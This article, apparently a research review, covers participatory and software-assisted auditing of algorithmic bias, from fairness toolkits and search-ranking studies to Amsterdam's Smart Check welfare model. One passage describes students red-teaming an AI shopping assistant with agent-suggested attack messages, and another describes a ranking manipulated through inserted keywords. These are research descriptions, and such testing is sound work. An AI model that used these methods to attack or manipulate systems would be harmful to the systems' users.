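An organiser who wants both kinds of finding could let people explore freely first, save those results, and only then teach them about bias. The workshop followed this order. The teenagers also seemed to enjoy free exploration more, and they laughed and talked a lot. With the tool, they worked more on their own, and disgust was among the feelings they reported most often.

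### Naming a harm is easier than measuring it

All these users could see a system's output, but in health care a patient may never see the prediction that affects them. For *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 17 people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents.

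Participants examined two systems. SPARRA, which the Scottish health service uses, predicts which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The School Attachment Monitor is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Participants had to list each system's possible impacts, decide how to measure them, and suggest tools that would help.

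They were good at the first task. They named some impacts missing from existing lists of AI harms, and some that, according to one of the researchers, the systems' developers did not seem to have considered. They also wanted the audit to record benefits, although the researchers had initially focused on risks and harms.

Participants found it daunting to decide how to measure the impacts. For example, to test a patient's fear that a high SPARRA score will make people anxious, an auditor has to decide who counts as anxious, when to ask them, and whom to compare them with, since people likely to need hospital treatment may be anxious anyway. The auditor would also need to know whether patients learn their scores.

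The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that participants responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of how others had used metrics. This fits Glasgow's earlier credit studies, in which people could use metrics with a researcher's help, although a fixed menu limited what they could ask for.

Many participants asked for a third option because their judgements did not fit pass or fail. For example, a prediction might bring one patient earlier care and cause another needless worry. A third option would record such judgements more accurately, but it would also let a developer avoid deciding on any awkward result. An audit could require anyone who chooses the third option to write down what they would need to know to decide.

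### The search result that looked normal

In late 2025, another group at Glasgow tested how well people notice problems in search results. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops with 21 people, who audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles. The researchers had built the search engine, so they knew exactly how it worked.

Participants first searched for "famous doctor" using BM25, an older method that matches words. It returned many pages that contained the right words but had little to do with famous doctors. They then tried MonoT5, a language model that takes the first 100 results from BM25 and sorts them by meaning. A standard measure of search quality, called NDCG, gives more credit to relevant results near the top:

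$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i rel_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

In its simplest form, $rel_i$ is 1 if the result in position $i$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1, the highest possible score. But participants noticed that MonoT5's results were mostly men and mostly European. The formula doesn't measure this, so a list of ten relevant people scores 1 whether it has ten men or five men and five women.

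Before using the search engine, the participants had looked at a Wikipedia search for "chemist" whose results also lacked diversity, and the researchers had encouraged them to think about representation. The workshops therefore cannot show how many people would notice such a skew unprompted.

Participants also could not tell where the skew came from. Wikipedia may have fewer articles about female doctors, BM25 may have left those articles out of its first 100 results, or MonoT5 may have ranked them lower. MonoT5 could not recover articles that BM25 had left out. Participants asked for information about where the articles came from and how they were ranked. After getting filters and an automatic fairness setting, one participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

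In the last task, the researchers tested participants with a manipulated search result. Participants searched for Tylenol, a brand of painkiller, and saw five results from MonoT5. One was a biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th. The researchers had raised its rank by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and the text shown below it.

At first, participants accepted the results as genuine. They questioned the biography only after the researchers prompted them several times to look more closely. Even then, some guessed the wrong cause, such as an AI hallucination or a publicity stunt by Keaney.

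Rezk and colleagues think participants had come to trust MonoT5 because it had done so well on the earlier search. This is plausible, but every participant had used MonoT5 before seeing the altered results, so the study can't separate trust from tiredness or a habit of skimming. Whatever the cause, people who had come to audit a search engine overlooked an odd result in a list of five. Missing results would be even harder to notice, because a user who searches for doctors can see that a list contains few women but not which women it should have included.

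### When every user sees a different system

Twitter's users could try one another's photos and get the same crop. Reproducing a result is harder with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and adapts to each person. If one user reports a patronising answer, another may enter the same question and get a good one, even if the report is right.

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing at the Interaction Level*, Cha (2026) argues that most current audits will miss harms of this kind. Many audits test a chatbot with no memory of the user, but harms can build up over many conversations. They often treat a demographic group as if all its members objected to the same things. They also tend to test only once, although people change their minds. Someone might at first enjoy getting recipes from their own culture, then later feel that the chatbot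 is stereotyping them.

Cha accepts that WeAudit and similar projects treat harm as dependent on context. But Cha criticizes them for usually asking for people's views at particular moments, such as when a tool is being designed or after something has gone wrong, and then combining those views into one description of the harm.

Cha argues that if a chatbot had to learn what each person finds harmful, the burden would fall mainly on minorities. Suppose a chatbot needs five corrections before it drops a mistaken assumption about a user, and its default assumptions suit 90 users out of 100. The other 10 would have to make all 50 corrections. They may also have to reveal more about their religion, health or income to explain what was wrong, and the chatbot could use that information to stereotype them in new ways.

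Cha instead proposes letting users mark a harmful moment during a conversation and optionally explain it. Users could also see other people's descriptions of similar experiences and accept, change or reject them. Each user's marks would influence the answers they get later, so reporting would bring them some benefit. Cha acknowledges that people could misuse such a system, that companies could ignore it, and that constant disagreement would make harm difficult to measure.

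*Identifying Harm* is an argument without new data, so it is unknown how many harms current audits miss. Some of its evidence also suggests that ordinary tests can catch part of the problem. Cha cites a finding that GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to those with names associated with women. Researchers can test for that pattern by changing a name, without following anyone through months of conversation.

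A single user would have little chance of finding it, because being offered *Little Women* once is not suspicious. Cha's proposal would not help much, since it covers only harms that people notice and feel bad about. An auditor could find unnoticed harms by examining many people's conversations together, but would need access to the private information that Cha does not want users to have to give up.

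## How much can software help people find bias?

Software can find patterns across thousands of users that no single user would notice. Fairness toolkits calculate metrics, subgroup finders search for groups that a model serves badly, and AI agents suggest tests and assess the model's answers. All three can speed up the search for bias, but people often misread the output or accept it without checking.

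### What toolkits calculate

To use a fairness toolkit, a developer supplies each person's group, the true outcome and the model's prediction. For the lender with 200 applicants, a toolkit could produce the earlier table of approval and error rates almost instantly. Liu and colleagues compare several toolkits, including these three:

| Toolkit | Developer | Compares groups | Compares similar individuals | Can adjust the data or model |
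|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | University of Chicago | Yes | No | No |
| AI Fairness 360 | IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft at first, now a volunteer community | Yes | No | Yes |

One common adjustment gives some training cases more weight than others. For group $g$ and outcome $y$, the weight is

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

In the loan data, half of all applicants belong to group A and half of all applicants would repay, but good borrowers from A make up 30% of the total. Each of them gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Good borrowers from B make up 20% and each get a weight of 1.25. After all the weights are applied, half of each group appears to repay, so a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to favour group A.

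The real repayment rates are still 60% and 40%, and the lender still has to decide whether it may properly act on that difference.

### What practitioners do with toolkits

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit. They had to build a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, then try out Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 while explaining their thinking aloud.

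Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered that other features might act as proxies for them. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean in practice.

Some participants changed the problem to fit the software. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. This can hide bias. Suppose a school tutors everyone with a predicted grade below 10 out of 20, and the model predicts 8 for boys who would score 9 but 3 for girls who would score 9. It puts all of them in the right category, so the metrics show no gap between boys and girls. But its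 predictions are 1 point too low for the boys and 6 points too low for the girls, which matters if teachers see the predicted grades.

Participants had only an hour, which may have encouraged shortcuts. But in a separate survey, 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution at work too. Personal experience sometimes helped where the toolkits could not. One participant, a former teacher, was wary of data on parents' jobs because teachers may judge pupils by how educated their parents are.

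*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examined whether toolkits change how people work. Thirty practitioners were asked to talk through building a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The ten who had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness then had a tutorial on one toolkit and did a second, similar task. They had not readily thought about fairness in the first task, but after the tutorial they compared metrics and considered remedies.

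The toolkits also encouraged a "checkbox culture". Some practitioners ran every metric without considering what it meant, or accepted a model once an arbitrarily chosen score looked good enough. Six of the 10 newcomers used the toolkit without questioning it, as did 4 of the 9 people with some experience and 2 of the 11 with the most. People who had learned about fairness from researchers or colleagues in other fields were more likely to choose metrics that suited the case.

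The researchers saw no sign that toolkits affected how practitioners thought about wider harms, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all. Even the newcomers' progress may have come partly from the interview itself, since one of them credited the discussion more than the toolkit. In 2025, Balayn's *Harmful Impacts of ML* still found no standard across developers' concerns and practices.

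*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) analysed 181 survey responses from software practitioners. Practitioners adopted fairness toolkits mainly out of habit and because they expected the toolkits to work well. The researchers recommend making bias checks part of routine development. Developers would then test more models, but they could also easily run the checks without thinking.

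### When the display decides the winner

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three models for detecting toxic comments. Model A had ordinary training. The researchers had trained model B to give the same verdict when an identity word such as "gay" changed, and model C to be accurate for comments about each of several groups. Participants chose again after each new set of results.

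| What participants had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy for comments about each group | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| The same sentences with different identity words | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Results of their own experiments | 38% | 46% | 17% |

On each of the first three screens, the most popular model was the one trained to do well on what that screen showed. B went from two supporters to 16 when the screen changed, even though B and C were almost equally good. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on toxic and harmless comments) of 88.3%. Their balanced accuracy for minority groups differed from the overall figure by an average of 4.5 points for B and 4.6 for C. When identity words changed, B kept the same verdict for 74% of comments and C for 72%, compared with 50% for A.

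Participants all saw the screens in the same order, so they may also have learned as they went along. Even so, a company that shows its staff only one kind of metric may be making the decision for them.

Participants also found it hard to invent tests. Of the 97 sentence tests they customised, 54 used a sentence the researchers had supplied and changed only the identity words. Nobody tried a sentence that a good model should classify differently depending on the group named, such as a joke that relies on a stereotype and so is insulting about one group but harmless about another.

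### A decision tree for choosing a metric

Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose guides can be too vague to apply. Liu and colleagues built FairCompass, a visual tool that offers more specific help by combining a subgroup finder with a decision tree. The user answers questions about policy and the data, and each path through the tree leads to a metric.

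In one demonstration, a fictional practitioner audits a model that a lender wants to use to set loan sizes. The model predicts whether people earn over $50,000. To choose a fairness measure, she answers a decision tree's questions, saying that there is no affirmative action policy, that base rates are unequal but should be equal, and that occupation and working hours explain some differences in income. The tree leads her to conditional statistical parity, so she compares the model's predictions for men and women in the same jobs. Among executives and managers, the model predicts a high income 34 percentage points less often for women than for men.

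The demonstration contains a mistake that FairCompass did not prevent. The practitioner concludes that base rates are unequal, which may be true, but her reason is that two-thirds of the people in the data are men. The base rate here is the share of men or women who earn over $50,000, which does not depend on how many of each are in the data.

She also has to judge whether occupation is a fair explanation, since employers may promote fewer women.

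Liu and colleagues tested FairCompass only with this example, so it is unknown how real practitioners would use it. They warn that users may trust the tree too much. With the COMPAS data, a user could reasonably end up at demographic parity, which they think might perpetuate existing bias.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

The subgroup finder in FairCompass comes from an earlier tool, FairVis. Users can choose features and compare the resulting groups, or ask FairVis to suggest groups. It finds these with k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of a set number of centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Users can see the model's error rates for each group.

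The results depend on how the software measures distance. If it uses raw figures for age and income, two applicants whose ages differ by 30 years count as closer than two whose incomes differ by $1,000. Rescaling the figures fixes this, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each feature. FairVis also handles only yes-or-no classifiers, so it can't audit a ranking or a chatbot.

Slice discovery algorithms go further by using the model's errors to form the groups. Two of them, Domino and PlaneSpot, turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. They then look for slices, which are clusters of similar images that the model often gets wrong. A person looks at each slice and describes what the images have in common. Nobody has to label the groups in advance, so a slice could reveal a failure that no one had thought to check for.

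### Do people describe the groups correctly?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how 15 computer science students interpret slices, which are subsets of a model's data. The model had to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in photos. Since none of these is a person, the experiment didn't test whether slices help users find bias against people.

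Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photos. Domino or PlaneSpot had selected some of the sets, while others were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each set, the student described a kind of photo on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then gathered a fresh sample of photos that matched the description. With $D$ for all photos of the object and $\Phi$ for those that match, they counted a description as correct if

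$$\text{accuracy}(D)-\text{accuracy}(\Phi)>0.20$$

They found enough matching photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Students were right 35% of the time when working from random mistakes, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photos in a slice were no more reliable. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors and may select an unrepresentative part of a group.

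Suppose a model misses 30% of all stop signs, including 60 of 200 signs in snow. If a slice contains 20 of those 60, the viewer sees 20 failures in snow and concludes that snow caused them. The viewer doesn't see the 140 signs in snow that the model detected, so they can't tell that the miss rate in snow is also 30%. An auditor who sees 20 misread photos of older women could make the same mistake.

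Students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students viewed each slice, and at least one description differed for 75% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three descriptions differed for 30%. A team could use this disagreement to produce several possible explanations, but it would have to test each one on photos outside the slice.

### More results than anyone can read

Papers on newer slice finders use other kinds of test. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how well slices match known groups of errors, which does not show whether people would describe those slices correctly. The user study in *HiBug2* (2025) asked just four practitioners which of two tools they preferred.

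Software can now search on a much larger scale. *FailureAtlas* (2025) used an automated search to find 247,430 error slices for one image generator and 439,942 for another. Most of the examples are ordinary mistakes, such as failing to draw a recognisable screwdriver, rather than biases. One person spending ten seconds on each item in the shorter list would need about 17 working weeks, so deciding which results matter becomes the main task.

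An auditor also can't treat every result as a finding. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes the subgroups from one such search on language models as illustrations, not confirmed findings. In one test, the error rate was 88% for questions with two particular properties and 95% after the software added a third. A search through many combinations will turn up some high error rates by chance, so the auditor needs new data to check whether the third property contributes to the errors.

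### AI agents that work beside the auditor

AI agents can help people invent tests and judge the answers, as well as calculate and search. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration and used it to test a shopping assistant. The system adds four agents to WeAudit, in which users learned from one another's examples.

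| Task | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Think of messages that might cause a failure | Suggests three at a time | Uses, edits or ignores them |
| Read the reply and choose the next step | Nothing | Decides |
| Judge whether the assistant failed | Flags a type of failure and its severity | Confirms or dismisses the flag |
| Write a report | Drafts it | Edits and submits it |
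| Combine the reports | Groups them by product, failure and method of attack | Nothing |
| Decide which findings matter | Nothing | Decides |

Seventy-one students tested the assistant in February 2026, spending 12 minutes with the first three agents and 12 minutes without them. Most had never done this kind of testing. About half worked with the agents first, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference between conditions.

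The average success rate, the share of a student's attempts that produced a failure, rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. In total, students reported 11 successes in 248 attempts without the agents and 51 in 310 with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 found no failures with or without them.

Those 35 were not necessarily bad at the task. Students made only about four attempts in each condition, so even if all 71 were equally skilled, about 28 would probably have found nothing.

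Bias is one of eight types of failure in the study. The others include invented product details, privacy breaches and unsafe advice, and the success rates combine all eight. The system's main test for bias sends the same request on behalf of two different kinds of customer and compares the recommendations. This takes more than one message, but the version that students used mainly supported single messages. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well agents help people find bias.

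With the agents, each student tried more methods of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5, but the number of failure types they looked for barely changed. The students as a group had already tried every method without help, so the agents broadened each person's search more than the group's.

Some students found the suggestions useful when they had no ideas of their own, but six said the suggestions influenced them. One began writing messages in a similar style. If every auditor starts from the same suggestions, a company may lose some of the variety it gets from involving many people.

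### More failures, or more willingness to report them?

Students decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded, and they could consult the agents' assessments. The success rate could therefore have risen partly because students changed what they counted as a failure.

The agent that detects failures flagged 275 of the 310 replies, and some students complained that it reported too much. When it flagged a reply, the student's record matched its failure type 96% of the time and its severity rating 81% of the time. Students also submitted 150 of 160 draft reports without changing a word. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

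They counted only 51 attempts as successful, so they did not accept everything. But they rated 133 replies as high or critical in severity, and at least 82 of those came from attempts they did not count as successful. They may have been rating the failure they were trying to cause instead of what happened. Anyone who ranks the reports by severity would need to know which one they rated.

Messages that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9% compared with 4.4%). The students may have learned from the suggestions, or they may have counted more replies as failures because an agent had flagged them. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing whether agents had helped, which would separate the two explanations. An audit could also ask people to record their own verdict before they see the agent's.

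### What practitioners wanted to know

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping and showed them the students' reports. The practitioners wanted to see what the auditors had covered as well as what had failed, because ten failures in 20 attempts is a much higher rate than ten in 2,000. They also wanted to replay the exact messages after a fix to see whether it had worked.

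The practitioners disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most common failures and another with the most severe. A third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. A dashboard that ranked findings only by frequency could put the problems the third practitioner cared about most near the bottom of the list.

Practitioners also wanted to check the agents themselves. One worried that generated messages would "converge upon averages", and others asked when someone had last updated the attack methods. The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may miss some of the same problems.

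Changing an agent can also make a product look better when it hasn't improved. Suppose 100 conversations contain 20 real failures. If the old detector catches 18 and its replacement catches 12, reported failures will fall by a third even though the assistant is the same. Running the new detector on the old conversations would expose the problem, but only if the company has kept them and recorded which version of each agent it used.

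### Which tasks to automate

Automation is easiest to justify for calculating metrics, repeating tests and keeping records. Software can send the same request for hundreds of pairs of customers, save every reply and run the test again after each update. It can also group reports, as long as people can open the originals.

Software can also help by suggesting groups and test messages, since Domino and the shopping agents each improved people's results. Auditors should first explore on their own, as the teenagers did in their workshop. They should then check any suspected group on new data, including cases where the model did well.

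People still need to choose the outcome and the metric, decide whether a difference has a fair explanation, and judge whether a reply would harm someone. Giving them the final say is not enough, because the students had it and changed only 10 of 160 drafts. A few planted errors would show whether reviewers were really checking, as with tired raters of medical answers.

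## When do audit findings change a system?

After reviewers confirm that a system is biased, someone who controls it still has to act. Auditors inside a company need to convince their managers, while those outside may need help from a newspaper, a court or a legislature.

### Why companies ask users to look for bias

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All 12 had involved users in testing AI products for harmful behaviour. Eleven also helped to sketch an ideal audit report and two ways of running an audit, one led by developers and one by users.

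The practitioners had already tried fairness toolkits or tests within their own teams. A toolkit gave them a number, but not the reason people with a certain identity found an output offensive. Their colleagues also had blind spots. One team invented profiles of Black artists to test a recommendation system, then realised the profiles contained only what a group of white people had imagined.

Five practitioners also wanted users' own words as evidence to persuade colleagues. One found that engineers who had been confident in their model became willing to talk once they heard from users. Another said that a bad experience worries a business owner more than a graph does.

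One team was building a model to predict who would donate to an institution, using a database that one practitioner described as "full of rich white people". After talking with donors from minority backgrounds, the team redefined the problem and changed how it developed its models. That practitioner was a senior director at a company with 10 to 50 employees, and probably had more say over the product than a researcher at a company of 25,000.

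Nine practitioners had tried to reach more people by crowdsourcing or by adding a way to report problems within the product. One asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, to flag offensive sentences, and the workers found many that the company's language models had missed. Another paid workers to look for bias in how software read handwriting in different languages.

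These platforms were less useful when the task needed people with particular knowledge. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts or previous users to find auditors. A US company with few Asian employees struggled to recruit people in Japan and Korea who could judge how it labelled the sea between the two countries, which disagree on its name.

### Why the findings stall

In an audit, a worker who contradicts everyone else may be the only one who recognised a harm, but crowdsourcing normally treats disagreement as error and ignores that worker. All 12 practitioners found it hard to combine users' reports for this reason, yet all 12 also said they needed clear numbers to convince their leaders. When one practitioner answered a request for a percentage with a more complicated story, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

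Eight practitioners said that companies respond to some users more than others. One admitted that if a major research institute and a single community college user both complained, the business team would prioritize the institute. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience.

Requiring evidence of a problem before testing can permanently exclude a group from audits. One practitioner could not get approval to test language software with marginalised communities because data scientists first wanted large-scale evidence. The company had none because it had never counted these people as users. The teams in the 2022 workshop study had the same difficulty when they asked for money.

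Six practitioners also mentioned the risk of bad publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Managers understandably prefer private reports, but a private report gives users little leverage if the company does nothing. Twitter dropped its automatic cropping after a very public complaint.

Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a convention from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, then publishes it if the company has not fixed it. This would be harder to apply to bias because, while both sides can usually test whether a security flaw has been fixed, they may never agree on whether a recommendation system has become fair.

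All the practitioners worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, and were keen to reduce harm. Companies that have never involved users may be even less receptive.

### Can consultation be worse than nothing?

A company can ask people for their views, make every decision itself and then advertise that it consulted them. One practitioner feared that collecting reports from the most marginalised users without fixing anything would amount to "ethics-washing". The company gains a reputation for listening, while the users give their time and may have to look at insulting material.

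The format of an audit can also rule out some conclusions in advance. Another practitioner pointed out that users in a developer-led audit look for mistakes in a product that they may believe should not exist. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) repeats a related warning from Abeba Birhane and colleagues that many audits evaluate a system without holding anyone to account.

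There are also good arguments for limited participation. A defined task is easier to pay for than open-ended discussion, and five practitioners could not see how to pay people fairly in a user-led audit. Giving users control does not guarantee equality, because confident users may dominate. The people best placed to recognise a harm are often those it hurts most, so asking them to run the whole audit adds to their burden. Some people may reasonably prefer to report one bad output and do no more.

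Limited participation is easiest to defend if it can change something that matters to the participants. It is harder to defend when they want the project to stop and the organisation wants to continue, as happened in Amsterdam.

### What Amsterdam wanted to predict

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) give detailed accounts of the project. Both come from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city shared its code and documents with the reporters and ran the reporters' tests on applicants' data.

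Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators could look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year.

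The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it marked any application scoring above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can act as proxies for ethnicity.

The model could not reject anyone. One person would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms.

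### What the Participation Council objected to

The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside consultancy and other bodies, which approved the project. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After hearing its objections, they reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But the council still wanted the project to end. In March 2022, after three meetings, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

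A rough calculation shows why the council might think so. According to Lighthouse Reports, the existing process flags about 7% of people. If both percentages applied to the same 1,000 applications, caseworkers would flag 70 people, and at least 40 would have committed no fraud. Some of those 40 might have made honest mistakes worth correcting, but others would face questions about their bank accounts for no reason.

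The city went ahead with the project, although the council's main advice was to abandon it. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", which is true of its input on the variables.

### One model and four ways to count its mistakes

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

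The reporters obtained results by gender, citizenship, parenthood and three age cut-offs. Their findings for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on the metric.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
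| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, which it called the false positive share. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden that every group should bear equally. It rejected the last measure as more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups.

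This choice makes the gap look smaller than the ordinary false positive rate does. If $p$ is the share of a group's applications that need investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)$$

The table implies that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be both blameless and flagged, but among blameless applicants, they were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

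The 60% figure also depends on investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective, so some of the flags counted as correct in the table may have been wrong.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern of errors and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The correction and its side effects

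The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigation.

Afterwards, both groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

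But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city did not see this because it had not checked for bias against parents. Taka and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained loan models on lay people's feedback.

Under the impossibility theorems, a more accurate model can still reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when groups have different base rates. What happened to parents resulted from this particular correction, and the city might have avoided it by including them in its tests.

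Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, pointed out in a letter to officials that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

### Why the pilot ended

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. It flagged more people than the existing process, although the aim had been to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The biases had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

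More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low and produced too many flags. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. If both rates were higher by the same proportion, chance would be a less likely explanation.

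Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with such bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy.

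The bias tests had more effect than the Participation Council's letter, which the city had received 20 months earlier. One reason is that the city had stated its goals for the model in advance, so a bad result was hard to dismiss. Politics also mattered, because the national childcare benefits scandal was still recent and Groot Wassink expected other parties to attack any sign of discrimination.

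Bias remained after the pilot ended because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model chooses applications better than staff do, which the pilot did not confirm.

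### Would an unbiased model have been acceptable?

Some of the people who worked on Smart Check saw the bias as a fault to repair. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold models to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. If both processes are biased, it makes sense to pick the one that harms fewer people and keep improving it.

Opponents rejected that choice. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about people's past to judge what they will do. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to challenge. Both objections would still apply if every number in the table were equal.

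Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, had expected the model to discriminate, but thought the existing system did too. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

A fairness audit can test Chen's argument by comparing the model with caseworkers, but whether the city should search for suspicious applicants this way is a political question that an audit can't settle. Amsterdam's elected council had little chance to discuss that question, because officials told its members about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after the city had been working on it for years.

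### When workers run the audit

Outsiders do not decide whether a company changes its system, but they can choose what to investigate. Two groups of researchers worked with Uber drivers to find out the company's take rate, the share of each fare it keeps. Binns and colleagues at Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built a data-sharing tool with a union in Colorado.

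| | UK audit | FairFare in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 258 | 45 |
| Trips | More than 1.5 million | 76,625 |
| Source of the data | Drivers' legal requests for their own data | Drivers' accounts, through the data company Argyle |
| Uber's take rate | Mean 25%, median 29% after the pricing change | Mean 30% over the whole period |
| Use of the findings | Evidence for campaigns and policy proposals | Evidence in negotiations over a state law |

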